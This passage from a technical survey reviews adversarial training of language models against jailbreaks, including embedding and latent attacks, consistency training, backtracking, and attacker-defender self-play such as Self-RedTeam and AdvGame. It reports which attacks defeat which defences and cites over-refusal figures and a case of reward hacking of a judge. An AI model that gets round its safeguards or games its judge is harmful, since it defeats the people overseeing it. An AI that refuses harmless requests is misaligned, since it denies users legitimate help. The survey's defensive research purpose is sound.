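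Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found a larger drawback. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, so the model had learned to refuse commands as well as harmful content. For the same reason, harmful requests phrased politely could get through. Standard knowledge tests missed the problem because testers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, but run safety tests with it.

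### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with the kind of ball that control researchers use. The attacker may shift each token's embedding by up to ε, which they set to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. It looks for the shifts $\delta$ that make a given harmful response $\hat{y}$ most likely, in ten steps of the form

$$\delta^{k+1} = \delta^k + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta^k)\big)$$

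where $x + \delta$ stands for the shifted embeddings of the prompt and $\eta$ is the step size. The policy then trains to give a safe response $y$ under the same shifts. One version, continuous adversarial training (CAT), keeps the three parts of R2D2's loss in a slightly different form. The other, CAPO, is closer to RLHF because it puts the attack inside a preference loss related to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\hat{y} \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

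CAPO treats the refusal as the preferred response and the harmful text as the rejected one. The reference model receives the unperturbed prompt and helps keep the policy from drifting towards refusing everything, so CAPO needs no separate harmless data.

They fine-tuned five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked each with 40 HarmBench requests. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a Zephyr model trained with CAT, compared with 40% against the R2D2 model. On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO stopped every attack they tried, but with only 40 requests, the true success rate could still be about 7%. CAT was less reliable, and PAIR still had a high success rate against the Phi-3-Mini and Mistral models trained with it. Models trained with either method refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2.

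Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper. Their attacker shifts the activations at four layers of the network, with a separate budget for each layer, and only at the positions of the prompt. The inner problem is again to make a specific harmful response likely. They combined this with embedding attacks and with refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers without any attacker. For Llama 3 8B, attack success rates were:

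| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the response) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (a token search like GCG) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompting combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

For every attack except PAIR, refusal training alone accounts for at least 80% of the reduction in attack success. PAIR provides the strongest evidence for the perturbations, because refusal training alone made that attack more successful. The automatic grader counted some failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower. The final model showed little over-refusal, complying with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell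 from 63.8% to 61.3%. Manual testing still found prompts that jailbroke the model.

These methods need much less compute than R2D2, though the size of the reduction depends on how it is counted. Xhonneux and colleagues report 299 times fewer passes through the network, but they assume that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 256 prompts each, while the HarmBench run made 500 updates with eight. With those smaller settings, R2D2's attacks need about 10.3 million passes, roughly 19 times CAPO's total. Sheshadri and colleagues report over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

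### From embeddings to real prompts

Real attacks lie far outside these balls. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are about 1.4 lengths apart, which is 14 to 28 times the ε that Xhonneux and colleagues used. By that estimate, changing even a single word moves the input outside the ball. The ball also contains no inputs with an added suffix, because the perturbation only shifts tokens that are already there. SA-PPO's attackers chose perturbations from the same ball it was trained on. Attackers of a language model use inputs from outside the ball it was trained on, so any protection has to come from generalisation.

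Some generalisation clearly happens. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with CAPO's loss but without the attack, robustness didn't improve, so CAPO's gains depend on the perturbations. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a sample of only four data points, all of them variants of one small model facing one type of attack.

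*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some transfer from embeddings to tokens. It analyses linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models, and derives a bound on the error under attacks on the actual input. The bound shrinks as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. Because the proof depends on the simplification, it doesn't guarantee robustness for any deployed model. The paper also proposes an additional regulariser and tests it on six real language models against six jailbreak attacks.

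*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Fu and others found in 2025 that training against suffixes made of real tokens protects against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. Defenders could then train on short suffixes, which take less compute, and still resist much longer ones. This would help against GCG and similar methods, but the result doesn't cover rephrased requests, which have no suffix.

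*MixAT* (2025) treats rephrasings as a separate perturbation set and combines discrete attacks with continuous ones during training, using about as much compute as CAT. This seems a sensible response to PAIR's persistence, since it moves the training set closer to what attackers do. It also brings back the original difficulty, because someone has to decide which rephrasings to include. Compute remains a concern too. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites the compute needed to search over tokens as the reason to work with embeddings.

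### The same answer with and without a wrapper

The method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the original smoothness regulariser. It adds an irrelevant cue to a clean prompt $x$ to make a wrapped prompt $x'$, then trains the model to treat $x'$ like $x$. The cue may be a role-playing frame around a harmful request, or a user's mistaken opinion in a factual question, which can lead to sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the facts). The true state behind each wrapped prompt is known because the prompt was built from a clean one.

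In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Irpan and colleagues took from earlier work, the current model $\pi_0$ answers the clean prompts and then trains for one epoch to give the same answers to the wrapped ones. For one pair of prompts, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big) + H\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

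The entropy $H$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the training minimises a KL divergence between the model's behaviour on the clean prompt and on the wrapped one. SA-PPO's regulariser is the same kind of divergence, computed for torques. Part of the guarantee also carries over, because total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the divergence for a pair were 0.02, the wrapper could lower the expected reward by at most $0.2\,R_{\max}$.

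BCT lacks the inner maximisation. SA-PPO trains on the worst reading it can find in the set, while BCT trains on whichever wrappers the researchers generated, and a low divergence on those doesn't limit the divergence on a new one. The control results give some reason for concern, since the Half Cheetah controller trained against a weaker attacker scored only 447 under strong attacks.

A second method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares internal activations instead of answers:

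$$\ell(x', x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - h_{0,t,l}(x) \big\|^2\right]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token position $t$ and layer $l$, and $h_0$ comes from the model before training. Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B by copying in activations from the clean prompt while the model read questions with a wrong suggestion from the user. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copied activations. In training, matching every position led to divergent behaviour, so they matched only the final stretch of text that both prompts share.

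They ran both methods on four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and on Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but BCT reduced jailbreaks more. BCT did not lower MMLU scores, and it raised them slightly on two of the 27-billion-parameter models. To limit over-refusal, they chose the training settings using a combined score that also counts answers to harmless requests. Training needs only modest compute because it involves generating answers and a short round of fine-tuning, without computing attacks. However, if a model already answers the plain version of a harmful request, training it to be consistent teaches it nothing useful.

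### When the attack adapts to the defence

Nearly all the success rates so far come from attacks that existed before the defence or ignored how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew the design and had ample computing power. Some attackers had full access to the network, while others saw only its text output. The tests covered jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads). The attacks came from gradient search, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, reinforcement learning, and an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

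Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. For two defences that rearrange or mark parts of the prompt, the success rate was as low as 1% under a fixed set of attacks but over 95% under the adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty automatic grader doesn't explain the result. They caution that the rates aren't comparable between defences, because they followed each defence's own test procedure.

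Three of the 12 defences rely on training the model, and all three failed. Circuit Breakers trains the model to disrupt its own activations when it is about to produce harmful output, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it against prompt injections. Embedding-space, latent and consistency training weren't among the 12, so how often adaptive attacks would succeed against them is unknown. However, Circuit Breakers is closely related to latent adversarial training, and it had also looked strong against standard attacks.

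In control, a new, learned attacker lowered SA-PPO's return on Half Cheetah by only a further 8%, whereas adaptive attacks on language models raised attack success rates from near zero to near 100%. Much of the difference probably comes from the threat model, since the Half Cheetah attacker has to stay inside the ball on which SA-PPO trained and a prompt writer has no such limit. Reinforcement learning transferred quite well as a way to attack language models. The learned attacker in the language-model tests was itself a language model, trained with GRPO using the attack's score as its reward.

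### Learning to take back a harmful passage

A newer approach trains the model to recover when an attack gets through. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) gave the model special tokens that mean "delete the last $X$ tokens". After supervised training on 300,000 examples, they trained the model with GRPO on its own responses, using a second language model as critic. The reward is +1 for a response with no violation and −1 for a violation that the model leaves in place. A correct deletion followed by a safe and useful continuation also gets +1, a poor repair gets −0.2, and an unnecessary deletion gets −0.5.

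This only partly solves the problem of wrong tokens staying in the state. Software between the model and the user removes the deleted tokens from the display, but they remain in the model's input.

The attack success rates below are for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first column shows results for harmful requests from a collection of user conversations, and the second shows results for an attack that plants harmful text after a harmless beginning.

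| Method | Harmful requests | Planted text | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned models | 24–28% | 68–81% | 65.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% | 62.6% |
| Circuit Breakers | 17–21% | 13–18% | 10.7% |
| Supervised backtracking only | 14–17% | 3–6% | 6.6% |
| Backtracking with reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% | 4.7% |

Rewarding safe answers did very little by itself. The gain depends on the model's ability to delete what it has written. When Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens in one of their trained models, the success rate on harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%. The model evidently still writes harmful passages fairly often and then retracts them. That is good enough when a company hosts the model and controls what users see, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware could read the raw output or block the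 tokens.

Training took about 800 GPU-hours per model, over six times as much as R2D2. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, but these tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Harmful requests still succeeded only 2–4% of the time when the critic was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%.

Sel and colleagues tested backtracking against one adaptive attack, a variant of GCG that also tries to suppress the backtracking tokens, and its success rate was the same 4.7%. This is more testing than many earlier defences received, but it is still narrow. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text still unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly. Their reinforcement learning attacker or a contest with human participants would be a much harder test of backtracking than another version of GCG.

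## Does training an attacker against a defender carry over?

R2D2 and the embedding-space methods train a language model against a search procedure that does not improve during training. Game-theoretic training replaces that procedure with a second learner, so the attacker keeps searching for new weaknesses as the defender fixes old ones. ATLA did this for controllers that receive false observations, and several groups have now done it for chat models. The training loop carries over well and makes models measurably harder to attack. The equilibrium guarantee holds only for an idealised game, and even there it is weaker than it first appears.

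### Learned opponents for robots

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) wanted simulated robots to cope with masses and friction that differ from those in training. Nobody can list every parameter that might differ, so they treated any difference as an extra force on the robot. Higher friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion. A second policy, the adversary, learns to apply the most damaging forces. In Half Cheetah it pushes on the torso and both feet, and its reward is the negative of the robot's.

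Pinto and colleagues' method, RARL, alternates between training the robot for some iterations against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against a frozen robot. The adversary has to keep learning because a robot can overfit to a fixed one. The adversary's maximum force sets the difficulty. With no force, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning, but with enough force the adversary can always stop the robot, which then learns nothing. They trained 50 controllers per task from different random starts. On the four harder tasks, RARL's controllers had a higher average return than ordinary ones, even with no adversary present.

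*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an adversary given exactly the opposite of the controller's reward almost always pushes as hard as it can. The paper adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward, so that weaker disturbances also earn reward and the controller can still learn. The game is then no longer zero-sum, since one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss. The choice of whether to make the game zero-sum also comes up with language models.

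RARL only tries to approach an equilibrium, because exact methods take time exponential in the number of actions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), which still builds on RARL, gives finite sets of states and actions as a condition that guarantees an equilibrium. Text meets this condition more easily than torques do, because a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length make the number of possible prompts and responses finite, though enormous.

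### What an equilibrium guarantees

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses matching pennies as a test case. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. A player who always shows heads will lose every round once the opponent notices, but one who shows each side half the time gets 0 on average whatever the opponent does. In equilibrium, both play this way.

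Training in turns can miss this equilibrium. If the first player shows heads, the second does best with tails. The first then switches to tails, the second to heads, and so on forever. Guo and colleagues show that repeated retraining of this kind is not guaranteed to converge, even in simple zero-sum games.

They study an attacker who controls the opposing player in a two-player game and falsifies nothing. Write $V(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the first player's expected return. At an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$,

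$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \quad \text{for all } \pi_1, \pi_2$$

The right-hand inequality expresses the equilibrium guarantee, a minimum return for the first player. To find such a pair, PATROL keeps a small population of policies for each player (two in the main experiments) and uses PPO to train each policy against its strongest opponent in that population. Guo and colleagues claim to prove that this converges to an approximate equilibrium if the learning rate is bounded and the value estimate is smooth. They also report that PATROL found the known equilibrium in all seven toy games they tried, while the older methods settled on a fixed strategy in at most 5 of 14 cases.

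They then froze the finished policies in six larger games, including simulated wrestling and StarCraft II, and trained new attackers against them. On average, the new attackers won less often than the opponents PATROL had trained alongside those policies. Against policies from ordinary self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself, new attackers could do better than the original opponents.

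The proof's conclusion is a strong claim to make about neural networks, and the inequality that motivates the algorithm supports only a weaker one. The inequality compares each policy with the strongest opponent in the current population, but a stronger opponent may exist outside that population. The guaranteed value can also be low. In one game, PATROL's policy for the first player beat its policy for the second only 24% of the time, so even a perfect guarantee would give the first player a win rate of only about 24%. Guo and colleagues say their guarantee no longer holds when players take turns, as in Go. Chat also involves taking turns, because the model reads the prompt before it answers.

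### New attackers beat defended Go programs

Go has exact rules, a clear winner and programs that play far better than any human. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes trained opponents that did not play Go well but beat KataGo, a leading open-source program, by exploiting its blind spots. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

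*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. The first added examples of a known attack to its training data. The second, iterated adversarial training, ran several rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist them. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network design was at fault. The version trained on the known attack never lost to the original attacker, but all three defended versions were still vulnerable to attacks of the same general type, called cyclic attacks, which involve a ring-shaped group of stones.

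This is discouraging for language models, because Go should be easier to defend. The paper notes that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary skill and robustness, whereas a chat model that becomes more cautious tends to become less useful. However, a chat model has the advantage that it can refuse any request, while no move in Go is safe in every position.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

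Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, base a theorem on this possibility of refusing. In their game, an attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $x$, a defender $\pi_D$ writes a response $y$, and a judge gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. The objective is

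$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Their training method, Self-RedTeam, uses the same model for both roles, with different instructions for each. As the attacker, the model rewrites a seed request, trying to hide the intent of a harmful seed or make a harmless seed look suspicious. As the defender, it then answers the rewritten prompt. In both roles it reasons first, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

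The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for harmlessness and another for refusing exactly when it should. The attacker gets the negative of both. If both amounts are 1, the payoffs are:

| Prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
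| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Without the harmless prompts, the defender could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. Training also adds two rewards outside the zero-sum game: one for both roles if they follow the required format, and one for the attacker if its rewritten prompt stays harmful or harmless, as the seed prompt was.

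At each training step, a frozen copy of the current model plays a batch of rounds. The algorithm computes an advantage for each token from the reward and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$, then makes a clipped update like PPO's. It normalises the advantages separately for attacker and defender, which Liu and colleagues found particularly important because the same weights learn from opposite rewards. The defender also sees half of the seeds unchanged. An optional supervised loss on 30,000 harmless examples, with answers from the original model, protects conversational quality. A run takes 200 steps, or two to four hours on four H200 GPUs.

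### The safety theorem

The theorem applies to the idealised game above and assumes that a refusal always scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. Let $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium and $V^*$ its expected score.

Suppose the defender switched to refusing everything. It would score 0, and since no player can gain by switching at an equilibrium, $V^* \ge 0$. Now suppose the attacker switched to sending one particular prompt $x$ every time. The attacker wants a low score and can't gain by switching either, so for every possible prompt

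$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D^*(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;\ge\; V^* \;\ge\; 0$$

No prompt can push the defender's expected score below zero, even one the attacker never sends. The proof needs no perturbation set, discount factor or distance between texts, so it fits language models much better than the bound from Zhang and colleagues. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the method's developers, presents the guarantee as conditional on reaching an equilibrium.

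Liu and colleagues conclude that every response is safe. This follows if the defender always gives the same response to the same prompt, but language models usually sample their responses, and a good average can include some bad ones. Suppose a share $p$ of the responses to $x$ are unsafe and score −1. The others score at most 1, so the average is at most $1 - 2p$, and the theorem gives only

$$p \le \frac{1 - V^*}{2}$$

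If $V^* = 0$, up to half of the responses to some prompts could be unsafe. That value is quite possible, because the attacker can send requests for which nothing scores better than a refusal. The guarantee is stronger for prompts that the attacker sends at equilibrium. An unsafe response to one of these prompts would contradict the equilibrium, because the defender could raise its score by refusing instead.

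Training won't reach an exact equilibrium, but the proof still holds approximately if the error is small. If neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching, the same two steps show that no prompt pushes the expected score below $-2\varepsilon$. However, $\varepsilon$ is hard to determine, because someone would have to show that no prompt lowers the defender's score by much, which is almost the same as showing directly that the defender is safe. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's responses were harmless nearly 100% of the time late in training, but this measures only its success against the current attacker.

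The proof also lets one player change while the other stays fixed. Self-RedTeam can't do this because its two roles share all their weights, so an update to the attacker also changes the defender. In the theorem, "safe" means only that the judge accepts the response, so the result would be much less useful if the model could exploit the judge.

A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, so satisfying it doesn't show that an assistant is useful. This defender's expected score is 0 for every prompt, and if the attacker sends only requests for which refusal is the best response, the pair is an equilibrium.

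In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards as soft versions of hard constraints that require the attacker to stay able to write harmless prompts and the defender not to refuse them. They say the theorem applies unchanged to this constrained game. That looks wrong, because both strategy switches in the proof break the constraints. A defender that switches to refusing everything also refuses harmless prompts, and an attacker that switches to always sending one hostile prompt no longer writes harmless ones. One could probably repair the proof by letting the defender refuse only harmful prompts and the attacker switch only on harmful seeds. But the repaired theorem would cover only attackers that obey the constraints, which real attackers don't have to do.

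### AdvGame: two models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject both the shared weights and the zero-sum rewards. Their method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a separate defender at the same time. They argue that sharing weights mixes up the two objectives, and that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The second claim seems too strong, since a model can behave differently under different instructions, but a defender that never practises attacking does avoid the problem.

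The AdvGame paper argues against zero-sum rewards because they would let the attacker win by getting the defender to write gibberish. The defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. Gibberish does neither, so an attacker rewarded only for making responses worse by these standards could succeed on both kinds of request without learning how to disguise a request. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Like the cooperative term for vehicle control, this keeps the attacker from settling on a crude strategy that teaches the defender little.

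The argument applies only partly to Self-RedTeam, whose judge would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. With the payoffs in the table, the attacker would get 0 if a harmful prompt produced gibberish, compared with −2 for a refusal and +2 for a harmful answer. It would get −2 if a harmless prompt produced gibberish. The attacker therefore still has a reason to seek harmful answers.

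The trade-off is that the theorem doesn't apply to AdvGame. Its proof requires the best prompt for the attacker to be the worst for the defender, and AdvGame's attacker has no reason to send a prompt that merely produces gibberish. Paulus and colleagues do show that their game has a unique equilibrium, because both models have a KL penalty. In their derivation, the defender's best response to a prompt doesn't depend on the attacker, which affects only which prompts the defender trains on. However, the derivation gives the defender the original request and its label, while in training the defender receives only the rewritten prompt. If the same text could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best response depends on how often the attacker uses that text for each.

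The judge in AdvGame compares two responses instead of scoring one, because Paulus and colleagues cite evidence that language models are more reliable at comparing than at scoring. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two responses to each. A first check discards prompts that change the subject. The judge compares responses without seeing the rewritten prompts, which gives the attacker fewer ways to manipulate it. Both models train on the resulting winners and losers with a DPO loss. When Paulus and colleagues switched to a scoring judge, safety and utility both got worse even though the measured rewards looked better. They interpret this as reward hacking, although the two reward curves came from different judges and aren't directly comparable.

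AdvGame also uses a KL penalty to keep its attacker close to its starting model, a restriction that real attackers don't have. The penalty keeps the attacker's text readable, which makes the search manageable. Paulus and colleagues say they don't aim for robustness against unreadable attacks such as GCG, which they would leave to filters that detect improbable text.

Nash learning from human feedback is a game without an attacker. As Paulus and colleagues summarise it, Munos and others treat preference training as a max-min game between two language models. Both models answer the same prompt, and a preference model picks the better response. Without KL penalties, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. This is useful when preferences are circular, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores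 can represent. But the opponent can only write a better response and can't change the prompt, so the equilibrium is no evidence that the policy resists jailbreaks. WaltzRL, which Paulus and colleagues also describe, trains a defender and a safety judge as partners.

### How much the attacker adds

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared self-play with a simpler method that uses the same reinforcement learning but trains only the defender, on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives attack success rates on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection that also supplied the undisguised training seeds. Both trained versions use the supervised loss.

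| Model | Original | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |

Training on fixed prompts accounts for 64% to 90% of the total reduction. The learned attacker adds a further gain for every model on this test. On a set of stored HarmBench attacks, however, self-play did slightly worse than fixed prompts for Qwen2.5 7B (16.1% compared with 15.9%) and Llama (14.4% compared with 13.7%).

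The paper's headline figure, a safety improvement of up to 95%, matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests, where the rate of harmful responses fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. For the four models that already had safety training, the average relative improvement across the tests ranged from 33% to 45%. Gains were also moderate against attacks that adapt to the model's replies. For Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

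Self-play had a clearer effect on the variety of attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. This supports training both sides, as RARL and Self-RedTeam do. Playing both roles takes 44% to 48% more time than training the defender alone, a modest increase compared with the token searches of R2D2.

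Training made the model safer but less useful unless it included the supervised loss. Without that loss, the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate in AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With it, the win rate rose to 38.1%, but attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 37.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% without it. The model still answered 96.9% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 99.2% before training.

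Liu and colleagues also tested the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues. The Llama model trained this way complied with 0.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 92.4% for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 99.8% compliance for their own Llama model on a different test. The gap between the two papers' results is so large that differences in the test prompts or setup probably explain part of it, but the 0.4% figure still casts doubt on the claim that latent adversarial training causes little over-refusal.

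### AdvGame and Self-RedTeam compared

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on HarmBench requests, using a version of AdvGame with the DPO loss and averaged weights. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to reword requests, but it searches over many branches. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
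|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 15.9% | 9.7% |

AdvGame does much better on readable attacks and about as well on GCG, which is consistent with the restriction on its attacker. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the game's design. AdvGame's runs could use up to 768 GPU-hours (16 H200 GPUs for 48 hours), while Liu and colleagues report 8 to 16 GPU-hours per run. AdvGame's judges were also larger, with 32 or 70 billion parameters compared with 7 billion for WildGuard.

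Other experiments in the paper separate the effects of these changes somewhat better. A version of AdvGame that used GRPO and numerical scores, but kept the separate models and non-zero-sum rewards, still reduced PAIR's success rate on Qwen to 15.0%. With pairwise judgements and the DPO loss instead, it fell to 7.2%. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving its jailbreaks during training, the defender ended up less safe, so training the attacker does contribute to the defender's safety.

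AdvGame mostly preserved the models' general abilities. Scores on Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares answers to difficult requests, rose from 55.5 to 61.3 for Qwen and from 33.6 to 41.0 for Llama, though Qwen's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.1 to 64.5. Self-RedTeam's Llama version fell from 29.9% to 13.1% on AlpacaEval in this comparison, a much larger drop than the one Liu and colleagues reported in the Self-RedTeam paper, from 24.7% to 21.4%. Paulus and colleagues trained that version from the public code, so their reproduction may explain part of the difference.

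Over-refusal remained a problem for both methods. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look suspicious, compliance for Llama fell from 98.8% to 72.8% with Self-RedTeam and 69.9% with AdvGame. The GRPO version of AdvGame had the lowest attack success rates on Llama, including 7.6% for PAIR and 9.4% for GCG, but it complied with only 45.6% of these harmless prompts. Some of its apparent robustness probably comes from refusing more often.

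PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt their prompts to the model under attack, but Paulus and colleagues ran them with default settings, and none was designed to defeat AdvGame. AdvGame's defender had also already trained against AdvGame's own attacker. KataGo and PATROL faced a harder test, in which researchers froze the finished defender and trained a new attacker against it. Training a new attacker matters because the KataGo version that never lost to the original attacker still lost to new ones. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacker could be used to test a chat model in the same way.

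## Do corrections for random reward errors carry over?

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame learn from fallible judges, and verifiers used to train other models are fallible too. Classic reinforcement learning corrects for random reward errors by measuring how often each type occurs and adjusting the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. The same formula applies to language models, but GRPO cancels the correction. In versions of GRPO that don't, the correction mostly just rescales the rewards.

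### Inverting the confusion matrix

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that something replaces the true reward with another one at fixed random rates. A confusion matrix $C$ holds these rates, and its entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability of observing reward $R_k$ when the true reward is $R_j$. The learner then trains on surrogate rewards

$$\hat{R} = C^{-1} R$$

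where $R$ is the list of possible reward values. The surrogate equals the true reward on average. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy. It needs more data, and their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/\det(C)^2$. If errors flip 10% of low rewards and 20% of high ones, the determinant is 0.7 and the bound roughly doubles. At 30% and 40%, it grows elevenfold.

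When the error rates are unknown, the method estimates them from repeated observations of each state-action pair. It takes the most common reward as the true one and counts the others as errors. This requires the true reward for each pair to be fixed. Exact screens seldom recur in Atari games, so Wang and colleagues treated adjacent frames as the same state.

In tests with PPO on five Atari games, the correction with known error rates raised the total score by 70% at 10% noise and by 120% at 30% noise. With estimated rates, the gain was a little over 80% at both levels. Results varied a lot between games, and in Seaquest at 30% noise, the score with estimated rates fell from 409 to 262. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) later extended the confusion matrix to continuous rewards and to errors that change which policy is best.

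The estimation step doesn't work for text. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, and a rule-based checker always gives the same result for the same response. The error rates have to come from a second, more reliable source.

### How often verifiers err

A verifier that gives 1 or 0 can accept a wrong response, with false-positive rate $\rho_0$, or reject a correct one, with false-negative rate $\rho_1$. The determinant of its confusion matrix is $c = 1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$.

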